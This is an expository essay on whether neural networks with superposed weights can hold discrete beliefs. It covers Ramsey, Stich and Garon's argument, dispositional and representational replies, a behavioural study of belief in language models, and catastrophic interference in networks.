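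A larger network can store more facts, but how many more depends on the storage method. With the plain Hebb rule, the network's answer to a stored question is the right answer plus crosstalk from every other fact. In a network with n weights and M stored facts, the crosstalk is typically about √((M − 1)/n) if the codes are random strings of positive and negative values, scaled to length 1. With 10,000 weights and 100 facts, this is about 0.1, too little to confuse +1 with −1. With 2,500 facts it is about 0.5, and roughly 2% of the answers would have the wrong sign. With the correction, the same network can store up to 10,000 facts without crosstalk, as long as their inputs are linearly independent.

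Networks that recall whole patterns have a similar limit. LibreTexts gives the capacity of a Hopfield network, in which every unit connects to every other, as around 0.18 memories per unit, or about 18 memories for 100 units. A standing belief in such a network can be separable from its neighbours when there are few of them, but stop being separable as the network stores more.

### Can one fact be active while another is idle?

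Functional discreteness also requires that one belief can have effects while another does nothing, as when Clouseau uses his belief about the train but not the one about the hotel. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, read Ramsey and colleagues as assuming that when the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every other representation they encode is active too. As a counterexample, they offered a concrete model whose distributed representations were supposed to act separately.

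The four-weight network shows how this might be possible. When it stores only the kangaroo and dog facts, the dog fact contributes to all four weights. When the network is asked about kangaroos, those contributions add −¼, +¼, −¼ and +¼ to the total, so they cancel out. The dog fact changes what passes through each connection but not the answer.

Whether that counts as idle is debatable. Two evenly matched teams in a tug-of-war don't move the rope, but they aren't idle. An eliminativist can say that the dog fact is similarly active at every connection, and that only an observer's chosen way of dividing up the weights separates it from the kangaroo fact. Defenders of the original argument made a similar complaint about Forster and Saidel's model, that none of its features was both truly discrete and truly distributed.

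The complaint has some force, because nothing in the list (0, 1, 0, 1) shows that it is the sum of two facts. But the division is not arbitrary once the two inputs are given, and we can use it to predict correctly what happens when someone removes either fact. People who say that Clouseau did not use his belief about the hotel usually mean that it played no part in how he reached the conclusion, and they have no opinion about whether small effects cancelled out in his brain.

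### What the four-weight network leaves out

The exact correction depends on the output being a simple weighted sum. Such a network cannot produce some sets of answers, as the rabbit case shows. Hidden units can overcome this limit, but changing a weight that leads into a hidden unit changes the hidden patterns for many inputs, and the rule each unit applies to its sum can magnify or shrink the effects. A trainer can still look for a direction of weight change that preserves the old answers, but a direction that preserves them for a small change may not do so for a large one.

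Network A has 73 weights and biases for only 16 propositions, so it may be possible to change one answer while holding the other 15 steady, depending on the trained network's particular weights. Researchers now use the same kind of correction to edit facts in language models, where they can test how well it works with many layers.

The four-weight network also does no reasoning. It got wombats right because of how their code overlapped with the others, and would have given the same answer whatever the code stood for. A person's beliefs support one another. If Clouseau thinks the butler lied only because he believes the morning train wasn't running, he should give up that conclusion when he learns that it was. A correction that changed only his belief about the train would leave him still believing that the butler lied.

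## Do standing beliefs have to be physically distinct, or only distinct as dispositions?

A person could have one standing belief without another even if the two were not stored in separate parts of the brain, because a disposition does not need a physical part of its own. Without separate parts, though, it is harder to see how one belief could cause an action while the other did nothing. Most replies to Ramsey, Stich and Garon try to explain this, but some philosophers concluded that beliefs are not inner causes.

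### Two dispositions with one basis

Beliefs that share weights could still be distinct as dispositions. Copper conducts both electricity and heat well, in both cases mostly because electrons move freely through the metal. These are still two dispositions, since diamond conducts heat even better than copper, through vibrations of its crystal, but hardly conducts electricity at all.

Treating beliefs as dispositions also helps with the complaint that the countless networks storing "Dogs have fur" have nothing in common that would support a generalization. Fragile objects are in a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on dispositions, some are fragile because of their irregular atomic structure and others because of weak bonds between their molecules. People still generalize about fragile things, but the generalization that they tend to break when dropped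 follows from the meaning of "fragile". Common sense also predicts what people will conclude from two beliefs together, as with the snow in the mountains and the late train, but two networks could both accept "Dogs have fur" and still differ in what they infer from it.

Common sense requires at most that people can lose a small cluster of beliefs and keep the rest, not that they can lose a single belief. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, discusses a version of the story about Henry in which he wakes from his nap having forgotten that he unplugged the phone. He has then also forgotten that he unplugged something, and that nobody can reach him by phone. People count these as different beliefs, so Henry has lost more than one. Superposed storage can allow the loss of a small cluster, as the four-weight network did when it lost the fact about dogs and kept the one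 about kangaroos.

### Can a disposition cause anything?

If beliefs are dispositions and beliefs cause actions, then dispositions must be able to cause things. Philosophers disagree about whether they can, even in a case as simple as a vase falling off a shelf and breaking. Some say the vase's fragility helped cause the breaking, and others say only its microstructure did.

*Three theses about dispositions* (1982), by Prior, Pargetter and Jackson, contains the best-known argument against treating fragility as a cause. (Frank Jackson later suggested to Ramsey and colleagues that beliefs are dispositions.) Its three theses are that every disposition has a causal basis, is distinct from that basis, and causes nothing. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson define the basis as the property, or combination of properties, that is enough to cause the characteristic effect once the triggering event occurs.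 For the vase, this is the microstructure that makes it break when it falls.

Their argument for the first thesis assumes a world in which earlier conditions determine everything that happens. If an object in that world would break when knocked, something about it must be enough, together with the knock, to make it break, and that is the basis. The second thesis rests partly on the fact that fragile things have different bases. If fragility were identical with each basis, the different bases would have to be identical with one another. The third thesis follows from their view of dispositions. *The Material Mind* explains that they regarded fragility as the property of having some other property that causes breaking. That other property, the microstructure, causes the breaking, so the fragility has no causal role.

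On this view, if beliefs are dispositions, neither Clouseau's belief about the train nor his belief about the hotel caused his conclusion. The same would be true in a brain that stored a separate sentence for each belief, so the problem is not specific to neural networks.

David Armstrong held instead that a disposition is its basis, which people identify by its effects because they don't yet know what it is. He compared this to genes, which biologists first identified by their role in heredity and later found to be sections of DNA. On this view, fragility can cause breaking because fragility is the microstructure. But the view has trouble when two dispositions share a basis. If Clouseau's belief about the train and his belief about the hotel are both the same set of weights, then he has one belief where we would ordinarily count two.

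One solution uses Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's definition of a basis as a property, since a thing can have many properties without having a separate part for each. *The Material Mind*, in a different argument, gives the example of a red billiard ball hitting a white one. The red ball's momentum, not its colour, sets the white ball moving, although both are properties of the whole ball.

When the four-weight network stores the facts about kangaroos and dogs, its weights are (0, 1, 0, 1). The kangaroo input is ½ at every unit, so the output is half the sum of the weights. That sum is 2, which gives an output of 1. The dog input differs only in its second and fourth values, which are −½, so the output is half of w₁ − w₂ + w₃ − w₄. This expression equals −2, which gives an output of −1.

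The two dispositions therefore depend on different properties of the same four weights, and only the sum of the weights affects the answer about kangaroos. The weights (½, ½, ½, ½) have the same sum but lack the property that the dog disposition depends on, and they give exactly the same answer about kangaroos. So the dog disposition is idle when someone asks about kangaroos, as the ball's colour is. Getting the same answer without that property is a better reason for calling the disposition idle than the cancelling of its contributions, because it doesn't depend on dividing each weight into a kangaroo share and a dog share.

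We can check that the weights add up to 2 without testing the network on kangaroos. In a large network, we might be able to describe the relevant property only by saying that the weights would produce "true" for a certain input. An explanation that cited this property would resemble the one Molière mocked, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". *The Material Mind* defends even this kind of explanation for particular cases. Someone who smoked opium might have stayed awake, or fallen asleep for another reason, so we learn something when we find out that the opium was responsible.

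A more serious limit is that each property explains only the answer to its own question. When a one-step network is asked whether the butler lied, it doesn't use its answers about the train and the hotel. So the properties explain how one disposition can be active while another is idle, but not how a person reasons from one belief to another.

A standing belief may also seem too permanent to cause anything at a particular time. Gilbert Ryle argued that politeness cannot cause someone to pass the salt, because the person was polite long before the meal. He thought the cause must be an event just beforehand, such as hearing a neighbour ask for it. *The Material Mind* answers with the example of a copper wire. A steady voltage and the wire's resistance together determine the current at every moment, although neither changes. Connection weights could be steady causes in the same way.

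### What would have happened without the belief?

Andy Clark accepted that a single belief can be a cause, but denied that it needs its own state in the network. On his account, as Stich reports it, a belief causes an action if the person would not have acted without it. If someone sees a car crash and dials 999, the British emergency number, their belief that there was a crash caused the call, because they would not have called without it. Their belief that cats have fur was not a cause, since they would have called anyway. This test does not require finding either belief in the brain. Clark thought that a believer must also grasp the concepts involved and have a conscious mental life.

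Applying Clark's test to a network requires deciding what the network would have been like without the belief, and there may be several candidates. With the weights (0, 0, 0, 2), the four-weight network answers correctly about kangaroos, dogs and cats. The table shows two ways to remove the fact about cats.

| Change to the weights | Kangaroos | Dogs | Cats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 | −1 |
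| Add (½, ½, ½, −½) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| Add (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 | −1 | 0 |

If the network had lacked the fact about cats, it would have answered differently about dogs after the first change but not after the second. Philosophers often evaluate such "what if" claims by imagining the smallest departure from how things are, but here the departure can be measured in two ways. The first change moves the weights less, by a distance of 1 rather than about 1.4, while the second changes the answers less. Clark's test seems to require measuring by the answers, because we ordinarily imagine a person who lacks the belief about cats and otherwise thinks as before, whatever their brain would have to be like.

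Stich objected that Clouseau could have fallen back on his belief about the hotel, in which case the test wrongly implies that his belief about the train did not cause his conclusion. Stich pointed out that such cases are common, since people often have several beliefs that could each lead them to the same conclusion, and several combinations of beliefs and desires that could each lead them to the same action.

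This is a good objection to treating Clark's test as a definition of causation, but it isn't specific to beliefs or networks. Suppose two people throw stones at a bottle, and the first stone breaks it just before the second arrives. The first stone caused the bottle to break, even though the bottle would have broken without it. We can tell because we can follow the first stone's path to the bottle.

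In Clouseau's case, something must correspond to the path of the stone. In a mind that stored separate sentences, it could be the retrieval of the sentence about the train. In a network that reasons in steps, it could be the activation pattern for the proposition about the train. So on the common-sense view there must be a fact about how the person reached the conclusion, whereas Clark's test shows only whether they would have reached it.

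According to a later defence of Clark's approach, the difficulty comes from superposition, where the same weights store many beliefs, and not from distribution as such. If a belief were spread over a thousand weights that stored nothing else, its involvement in an inference would be no more puzzling than that of a belief stored in one place. The defence modifies Clark's account of causation to cover superposed storage, and concludes that people can still give informative explanations of what a network does by citing some of the information it stores. The four-weight network supports this conclusion for answers that take a single step. Explaining cases like Clouseau's, where either of two beliefs could have led to the same conclusion, still requires a fact about the process.

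### Discrete at one level and scattered at another

Egan gave a different defence. She granted that, according to common sense, beliefs are inner causes and something like propositional modularity is true. But she argued that these are claims about beliefs, and that common sense includes no claims about what beliefs are made of.

Egan claimed that Ramsey and colleagues assumed without argument that a representation must be a separate part of the network to cause anything. She added that beliefs could be causes even if the best theory of the network did not include the structures that realize them. A lower-level science often doesn't need to describe the structures that matter at a higher level.

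Egan's example was the gene for sickle-cell anaemia, which has a distinct role in molecular genetics because it causes the disease. She wrote that the gene had no biochemical characterization yet, and that the complex of chemicals realizing it was unlikely to have any theoretical significance in biochemistry.

The example works against her. Scientists had traced sickle-cell anaemia to a specific molecular change decades before 1995. A single altered letter in the DNA for one part of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, replaces one amino acid with another. The altered molecules tend to stick together in long fibres when they give up their oxygen, which distorts the red blood cells. The gene occupies its own stretch of DNA, and biochemists can explain in detail how it causes the disease. If beliefs were like this gene, each would have its own place in the weights, which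 is what Ramsey and colleagues said these networks lack.

However, her general point still holds: things can be discrete at one level without having separate parts at the level below. For example, radio signals can share an aerial and still be distinct.

The signals in the aerial are separable because they have different frequencies and a receiver can respond to one frequency at a time. A defender of beliefs still has to show what allows a network to use one stored belief and not another. Egan's argument shows that scattered storage does not imply that there are no beliefs, but only studying a given network can settle whether it has discrete beliefs.

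### Are beliefs inner states at all?

Clark and Egan both tried to show that beliefs can be causes in a network with superposed storage. In *Not The Mind's New Science?*, van Gelder accepted that such networks contain no discrete inner states that could be beliefs, but disagreed with Ramsey and colleagues about what follows. He concluded that if people clearly have beliefs, and their brains work like these networks, then beliefs are not discrete inner states.

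Philosophers had already offered other accounts of belief. For Ryle, believing something meant tending to act in a wide variety of ways, depending on the circumstances. Daniel Dennett held that beliefs are abstract states that an observer attributes to a whole system to predict its behaviour. Both thought that a believer needs complicated internal machinery to behave as it does, but neither identified beliefs with parts of that machinery.

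van Gelder admitted that this has a price. If beliefs are not inner causes of behaviour, the mind is more than the processing that goes on in the brain, and cognitive science studies only part of it. He compared the mind to an economy, which includes factories but also consumers, rules and exchanges, so that someone who studied only factories would not be studying the economy.

His argument also assumes that these networks contain no discrete beliefs, a premise he thought Ramsey and colleagues had defended successfully. The four-weight network gives some reason to doubt it. If a trainer can also remove one fact from larger networks without affecting the others, those networks give Ryle's view no particular support.

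Eric Schwitzgebel has defended a more recent dispositional account, in which believing something is fitting a stereotype, a cluster of things that people expect a believer to do, feel and conclude. A person can fit only part of a stereotype. For example, someone might sincerely say that all races are equally intelligent but always be surprised by intelligent remarks from members of one race. According to Schwitzgebel, there may be no simple yes-or-no answer to whether this person believes that all races are equally intelligent.

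The main alternative is that a belief is a stored representation. In the version Egan describes, which Jerry Fodor defended, believing that Clinton is a Democrat means having an inner sentence with that meaning and treating it in the way characteristic of belief. Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum defend a representational theory against Schwitzgebel. They hold that psychologists should find out what belief is from the regularities in how people acquire, store and change their beliefs, much as chemists found out what water is.

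Representational theories can more easily explain why a believer's dispositions go together. Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous, will probably refuse to wear one, wince at a colleague's and return one he gets as a present. If his belief just is this collection of dispositions, it is hard to see how it could also explain them, whereas a stored representation could produce them all. But even if something inside Harry must explain his dispositions, it need not be a separate item for each belief. The free electrons in copper explain both its electrical and its thermal conductivity, and a single set of weights might explain how Harry acts towards both ties and hats.

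On some intermediate positions, the causes of a system's answers matter as well as the answers. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, argues that language models can have "tacit knowledge" as the philosopher Martin Davies defined it in 1990, meaning a structure that causes and explains what the system does. Davies denied that neural networks could have it, but Budding argues that some features of language models' architecture meet Davies's conditions.

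### A behavioural test of belief

If beliefs are dispositions, researchers can look for them by studying behaviour. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a single number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a language model's answers to many questions about the same case.

They tested nine models on 500 cases from each of three domains. In the first, a model judged from a patient's profile whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read part of a game of Werewolf, in which some players have secret roles, and judged whether a certain player was a werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would have the higher average result.

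For each case, the researchers collected 16 responses. Three were reports of how likely something was, such as a probability between 0 and 1. The other 13 were decisions, and 12 of these came in three equivalent forms. For example, a model might be told to screen a patient if the probability of disease was at least one third. It might instead be told that missing a case was twice as bad as screening a healthy person, or be offered a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. An agent that cared only about the average outcome would say yes to all three when its degree of belief was above one third.

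Smolin and Wilder then fitted a statistical model in which each case had one hidden number between 0 and 1. They required that a higher number make the language model more likely to say yes to each decision. To test the statistical model on new cases, they estimated the hidden number from the three reports alone and used it to predict the decisions, then did the reverse. They measured success partly by concordance, the proportion of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing would give a concordance of 0.5.

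For highly capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 in all three domains, and the predictions accounted for about 60–90% of the variation in responses. Weaker models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers for each case did not noticeably improve the predictions. In the best models, predictions from a single stated probability beat chance by over 90% as much as predictions from all the other responses combined.

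The weaker models' decisions also tended to vary with how the question was put, and these models often accepted a bet only at a higher probability. This effect was largely absent in GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model whose thresholds the researchers examined.

This is good evidence that capable models have the kind of coherent dispositions that a dispositional account requires, at least for decisions of this sort. It is weaker evidence about standing beliefs, because the models always formed their opinions with the patient's profile or the game transcript in the prompt. No model had to keep a belief about a particular patient while processing something else, as people keep believing that kangaroos are marsupials while they think about other things.

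In a further experiment, two of the models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, wrote five separate pieces of reasoning about each of 30 cases in each domain, and then gave a probability five times after each one. About half of the variation in a model's answers about the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The weights were the same throughout, so a model's answer depended partly on what it had just written.

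The study also did not test whether beliefs are distinct from one another. Many responses about one patient fit a single degree of belief, but this does not show whether a model could lose that belief and keep its others, or use one while another was idle. Smolin and Wilder left open whether a belief requires a particular kind of inner state, and acknowledged that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A short program that calculated a patient's risk and compared it with each threshold would also pass their test, and few people would say the program believed anything about the patient.

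### Which views meet the demands of common sense?

All of these views can allow beliefs to last while the person isn't thinking of them. They differ mainly over whether beliefs can be gained or lost separately, and whether one belief can have effects while another has none.

| View of belief | Can a person have one without the other? | Can one act while the other is idle? |
|---|---|---|
| A separate stored representation | Yes | Yes, if the mind can retrieve one alone |
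| A disposition distinct from its basis (Prior, Pargetter and Jackson) | Yes | No, because only the basis acts |
| A disposition identical with its basis (Armstrong) | Only if the bases differ | Yes, if the bases are different properties |
| Whatever passes the "what if" test (Clark) | Yes, without needing separate inner states | Yes, but the test fails when another belief would have had the same effect |
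| An inner cause, however it is realized (Egan) | Yes | Yes, if the system can use one alone |
| A pattern in behaviour (Ryle, Dennett and van Gelder) | Yes | Not as an inner cause |

The remaining demand is to explain how beliefs have their effects because of what they are about. The first view meets it most easily, since an inner sentence can combine with others according to its structure. On the dispositional views, two people can share a belief by sharing the relevant dispositions, but these views do not by themselves explain why the belief about snow and the belief about the train lead both people to the same conclusion.

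None of the demands requires each belief to have its own weights. A person can have one belief without the other even if the two are distinct only as dispositions. But that distinction doesn't determine whether Clouseau used his belief about the train and not the one about the hotel, because he could have had exactly the same dispositions whichever he used.

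## Must a standing belief and the thought that expresses it be the same kind of state?

Ramsey and colleagues rejected activation patterns as beliefs because patterns don't last. Someone who matches thoughts with patterns and standing beliefs with weights escapes this objection, but only if a belief can be one kind of state while a person is using it and another the rest of the time.

Egan read Ramsey and colleagues as insisting on a uniform account, one that explains standing and occurrent beliefs in the same way. She suggested instead that a network's learning history and connection strengths might explain its standing beliefs, while the current activation pattern of its hidden units might explain its occurrent ones.

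Her reading fits only one of their two replies. The complaint that activation patterns vanish does assume that a single state must be both the standing belief and the occurrent one. The complaint about Inspector Clouseau doesn't depend on that assumption, because however we explain occurrent beliefs, we still have to explain how one standing belief can be used while another is idle.

### Fodor's core cases

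Egan also argued that the rival theory, on which the mind works with inner sentences, fails to give a uniform account. People have far too many standing beliefs to store a sentence for each. Fodor therefore required explicit symbols only in "core" cases, which he described in 1987 as "episodes in mental processes". If Clouseau reasons from the fact that the hotel is closed, his reasoning must involve an inner sentence with that meaning. Egan placed standing beliefs among the other cases, which are only dispositions. Nobody had explained how such a belief comes to play a role in reasoning, so she concluded that there was "at present no classical account of standing belief".

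This helps the connectionist a little, because if neither theory gives a uniform account, the lack of one is no reason to prefer inner sentences. But this point doesn't explain how Clouseau could use one belief and not the other.

The classical theorist can also reply to Egan's objection. O'Brien and Opie (1999), in *A connectionist theory of phenomenal experience*, describe classical theories as having a core store of explicit knowledge, from which the mind derives the rest as needed. If Clouseau once read that the hotel was closed, he may have stored that very sentence, which he can use when he reasons. On this version, the belief is the same kind of state whether or not he is thinking of it. The objection then applies mainly to beliefs that people may never have stored, such as the belief that there are fewer than ten planets.

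### A belief that never comes to mind

Suppose Clouseau knows nothing about the train but has believed for weeks that the hotel is closed. When he hears the butler's story, he immediately thinks that the butler is lying, without the closure crossing his mind. He would have mentioned the closure if anyone had asked about the hotel, and he would have accepted the butler's story if he hadn't believed that the hotel was closed. So the belief biases his inference without becoming a thought.

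O'Brien and Opie can explain this using a classification from Daniel Dennett. The classification is easiest to see in a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer whose head reads and writes symbols on a tape. Information is *explicit* if symbols on the tape express it, *potentially explicit* if the machine could write those symbols but hasn't, and *tacit* if it is built into the way the head operates.

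O'Brien and Opie count a stable activation pattern in a network as explicit because it is a distinct physical object with one meaning and other networks can respond to it. They require stability because there is no definite pattern to interpret while the activation values are changing rapidly. The weights hold information only "nonexplicitly". This information is potentially explicit because the weights let the network produce certain patterns, and tacit because the same weights determine how the network processes its input.

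A Turing machine's potentially explicit information has no effects until the machine writes it down. In a network, according to O'Brien and Opie, all the stored information is in a real sense active whenever the network responds to anything. It is therefore hard to see, on the classical theory, how an unwritten belief could ever affect the machine. The network theory has the opposite problem, since it is hard to see how a stored belief could ever fail to have an effect.

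So O'Brien and Opie can easily explain Clouseau's bias. The weights that store the hotel's closure helped produce the pattern for "the butler is lying", and no pattern for "the hotel is closed" had to occur. But if the same weights also store his belief that cats have fur, that belief was active in the same sense. To single out the hotel belief, we would have to ask which property of the weights his conclusion depended on, as we did with the kangaroo and dog facts in the four-weight network.

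O'Brien and Opie went further and identified conscious experience with stable activation patterns in the brain. Clouseau wasn't conscious of any thought about the hotel, so on their theory no network in his brain had settled into a stable pattern for such a thought.

Some experiments seemed to count against this. In 1972, Lackner and Garrett asked people to paraphrase ambiguous sentences as they heard them in one ear, while a context that resolved the ambiguity played in the other. The context strongly influenced the paraphrases, although nobody could report anything systematic about what they had heard in that ear. This suggests that the listeners' brains represented the context explicitly but unconsciously. O'Brien and Opie replied that the listeners had probably shifted their attention to the context for moments they later forgot, and that later experiments with better control of attention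 did not find the effect. They concluded only that the question was still open.

Their theory also led them to the odd conclusion that a digital simulation of a network contains only symbols that describe activation patterns, not the patterns themselves, just as a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. One can accept their division between explicit and nonexplicit information without accepting this conclusion or their theory of consciousness.

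### Information that guides without appearing

Horgan and Potrč (2010), in *The epistemic relevance of morphological content*, treat Clouseau's inference as an ordinary case. They define morphological content as information that is implicit in a system's standing structure and affects its processing without first becoming explicit in consciousness. They argue that people must rely on it heavily, because almost anything a person knows might be relevant to a new claim. Clouseau, for example, could not check the butler's story against each of his beliefs in turn.

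Stich (1994) reported in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* that Andy Clark made a similar point against Fodor. Fodor admitted that classical models work poorly when any belief might be relevant to any other. Networks are good at satisfying many constraints at once, and Clark claimed that the time they take does not grow exponentially with the number of constraints.

*Dispositional Beliefs* (Potrč, 2015), citing a 1996 book by Horgan and John Tienson, pictures the standing structure as a landscape. We can imagine a ball rolling over it. The ball's position represents the network's current activity, and the weights fix the shape of the ground. A standing belief is a hollow where the ball could settle, and the corresponding thought occurs when it does. In Clouseau's case, the ball rolls from the butler's story to "he is lying" without stopping in the hollow for "the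 hotel is closed", but that hollow affects the slope it rolls down.

In this picture, each belief has its own location, but beliefs are not independent of one another. Potrč says that incoming information constantly changes the distances between the points, although each belief has a stable kernel that changes only under enough pressure. This makes it easy to see how a belief could have an influence without coming to mind. It is less clear how one belief could have an influence while its neighbours have none, and Potrč does not describe an actual network in which anyone could check.

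Horgan and Potrč also disagree with O'Brien and Opie about experience. They claim that morphological content affects the overall character of a person's experience even when it doesn't become explicit, much as a lamp outside a picture can light the scene. On this view, Clouseau's suspicion feels different to him from a baseless hunch. They have a reason to want this to be true, because they hold that the character of someone's conscious experience fully determines whether their beliefs are justified. If the closed hotel made no difference to Clouseau's experience, it could not help justify his conclusion. A reader who thinks justification can depend on other things has less reason to accept their claim about experience.

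### Is any belief occurrent?

In *Unconscious Belief and Conscious Thought*, Crane argues that there are no occurrent beliefs. Beliefs have to guide what people do later, so persisting is essential to them. When Clouseau thinks that the hotel is closed, that episode of thinking ends once his attention moves on, so it isn't a belief, though it can have the same content as one. Crane calls it a thought, or more specifically a judgement. He points out that nobody talks about "occurrent knowledge", although people bring what they know to mind all the time.

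If Crane is right, we should not expect the same account to fit both beliefs and judgements, because a belief is a state and a judgement is an event, with earlier and later parts. Strictly speaking, we should match a thought with a network's *taking on* an activation pattern, which happens over time, rather than with the pattern itself, which is a set of values.

Crane considers the objection that this is merely a choice of words. He replies that using one word for something that ends when a person falls asleep and something that doesn't would only hide the difference between them. Pitt, in *Conscious Belief*, instead identifies belief with the conscious affirming of a proposition. He argues that saying an unconscious person believes something is like saying that she sings well. Just as "she sings well" means that her singing is good when she sings, "she believes it" means that she affirms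 the proposition when she consciously considers it.

The disagreement matters less for networks than it might seem. Something about the sleeper must explain what she would affirm, just as a singer who is silent still has a trained voice. That lasting condition and the act of affirming can be different kinds of things, whichever we call "belief".

Crane can say that the only judgement Clouseau makes is that the butler is lying. Crane notes that a state can change what someone is conscious of without becoming conscious itself, so Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed can contribute to this judgement while remaining a standing belief. If Clouseau later thinks "the hotel is closed" while explaining himself, that thought is a new event with the same content as the belief.

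*The Ins and Outs of Conscious Belief* rejects the arguments of both Crane and Pitt, and defends beliefs that are occurrent but unconscious. On this view, Clouseau's belief that the hotel is closed might have become active without his being aware of it. In a network, this would presumably mean that the pattern for "the hotel is closed" occurred on the way to the conclusion. O'Brien and Opie have to deny that a stable pattern could occur without his being conscious of it. An experimenter who could recognize the pattern might be able to settle whether it had occurred, but not whether it should be called a belief.

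In later work, Crane (2017) argues that a person's unconscious beliefs, which he calls their worldview, can be less specific and coherent than ordinary descriptions suggest. When we say that Clouseau believes the hotel is closed, we give a simplified model of his worldview, and we shouldn't expect him to have an individual state with exactly that content. This would explain why Ramsey and colleagues found no separate part for each proposition in Network A. But Crane's view also conflicts with some of what they said common sense requires. If Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train aren't individual states, there may be no fact about which of them he used.

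### What makes weights about anything?

Weights are only numbers, and it isn't obvious why any of them should represent a hotel. Clark thought that the random weights of an untrained network represent nothing. Stich agreed, but asked which parts of a trained network represent something, what they represent, when they start to, and how they could misrepresent it.

Much of what Clark wrote suggested that the hidden activation patterns are the representations, but these patterns, like the network's answers, change gradually during training. If we required an output of 0.9, the partly trained marsupial network would start to count as representing that kangaroos are marsupials when its weight rose from 0.6 to 0.95, although nothing special happens at that weight. Stich pointed out that inner sentences do not represent things to a greater or lesser degree, so Clark would need a different notion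 of representation. This is less of a problem if beliefs are dispositions, since someone who is still learning a fact may also be a borderline believer.

In *Mental Content and the Causal History of Neural Substrates*, Skokowski (1996) tried to explain the content of weights by their history. He assumed that B carries information about A if A causes B and B occurs only if A occurs. For example, a chair-shaped image on a camera's grid carries the information that there is a chair in front of the camera. A history of successful learning likewise causes a network to have certain weights. Skokowski argued that weights of this type occur only after such a history, because a network is very unlikely to have them otherwise. He suggested that people may acquire some implicit beliefs this way without being aware of it.

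However, ruling out chance doesn't rule out other causes. The six-unit network's weights work, but someone chose them because they were convenient numbers. Different lessons can also have the same result. Suppose a constable has never heard that the hotel is closed, but he too thinks the butler is lying, because he has met several people who falsely claimed to have stayed there. If the connections that lead from the story to the conclusion are the same in both men, those connections don't carry the information that the hotel is closed.

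Skokowski's account also assigns content to the weights as a whole. Network A's weights carry information about its entire training history, but this doesn't explain why some of that information is about dogs having fur.

The account also doesn't explain false beliefs. If someone trained a network to answer "true" to "Fish have legs", its weights would carry the correct information that this training took place, but the belief that fish have legs is false. Ramsey and colleagues quote Smolensky's remark that even when a network clearly gets the world wrong, a modeller can't necessarily trace the failure to any one state of the network.

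Weights might instead get their content from the thoughts they would produce. If someone asked Clouseau about the hotel, he would think that it is closed, and on this view that is why his weights store that information. This distinguishes him from the constable, who would have no answer. The view also allows for false beliefs and for weights that someone set by hand. But it makes the content of standing beliefs depend on the content of activation patterns, and that content then needs its own explanation.

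It also leaves the content of the constable's bias unclear. He might sincerely say that people who claim to have stayed at the hotel are as honest as anyone else, and still disbelieve each one he meets. Schwitzgebel discusses cases like this in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* (2008) and argues that a person's occurrent judgement can differ from their dispositional belief. He suggests, like Crane, that there is no such thing as occurrent belief. If a sincere judgement were just a standing belief that had become active, the constable could not judge these people honest without believing that they are. A defender of stored sentences can reply that he does believe it, but also has a second, conflicting belief that becomes active only when he hears a suspect's story.

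## Why does learning something new erase what a network already knew?

Training on a new item changes weights that old answers depend on. The usual training procedure, gradient descent, moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error on the current item, without taking errors on earlier items into account. Training the four-weight network on cats alone therefore disturbed its answers about kangaroos and dogs, although a different set of weights would have given the right answer about all three animals.

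### Sums with a one, then sums with a two

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen showed how bad the damage can be, and called it catastrophic interference. *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?* (Hetherington and Seidenberg, 1989) describes their network, which did simple arithmetic, as having 28 input units, 50 hidden units and 24 output units. Each number in a sum switched on three neighbouring input units out of a group of 12, and four more units coded the operation. Numbers that differed by one shared two units.

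When McCloskey and Cohen drew problems at random from the whole set of sums, the network learned them all. They then taught the sums in order, training the network on those containing a 1 until it made no errors, and after that only on those containing a 2. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 57% after one run through the new ones, and to 30% after a second. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), it got none of the old sums right after 15 rounds.

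The network had room for both sets, so the loss came from the order of training. The input codes help explain why the loss was so fast. "1 + 4" and "2 + 4" each switch on seven input units, and they share six of these. A training step on "2 + 4" therefore changes 300 of the 350 weights that carry "1 + 4" to the hidden units. Without hidden units, any step that moved the answer to "2 + 4" would move the answer to "1 + 4" six-sevenths as far.

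### Word lists

People also forget old material when they learn new material, but more slowly than networks do. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood had people learn a list of nonsense syllables paired with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then a second list that paired the same syllables with new adjectives. People's memory of the first list faded gradually, and they could still recall about half of it after 20 trials on the second.

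McCloskey and Cohen gave a network a similar task. Extra input units showed which list a question was about, so the two lists did not contradict each other and the network could in principle have kept both. But after it learned the second list, the network produced the second-list adjective for "dax" even when the input specified the first list. French reports that the forgetting was again catastrophic rather than gradual.

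In *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, Ratcliff (1990) tested recognition, where a person only has to say whether an item was on a studied list. His networks learned to reproduce each input pattern as their output, so a close match could count as recognizing the item. When they were trained on items one after another, they quickly lost even well-learned ones.

Ratcliff also found that more learning did not steadily improve the networks' ability to tell studied items from new ones, and sometimes made it worse. French describes an extreme version of this problem, which Sharkey and Sharkey called "catastrophic remembering". A network that has learned to copy enough patterns may become able to copy any pattern, and will then "recognize" things it has never seen. It gives the right output for every studied item, but its outputs can't be used to tell those items from new ones.

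### What remains of a forgotten sum

Hetherington and Seidenberg repeated the arithmetic experiment with 16 sums in each set. The average number of old sums that the network got right fell from 16 to 8.6 after one run through the new set, and to 2.8 after five. They then retrained the network on the old sums to test whether it had lost them completely. After 40 runs through the sums with 2, the network got 12.5% of the sums with 1 right. Three runs of retraining raised this to 86.3%, and five raised it to 97.5%.

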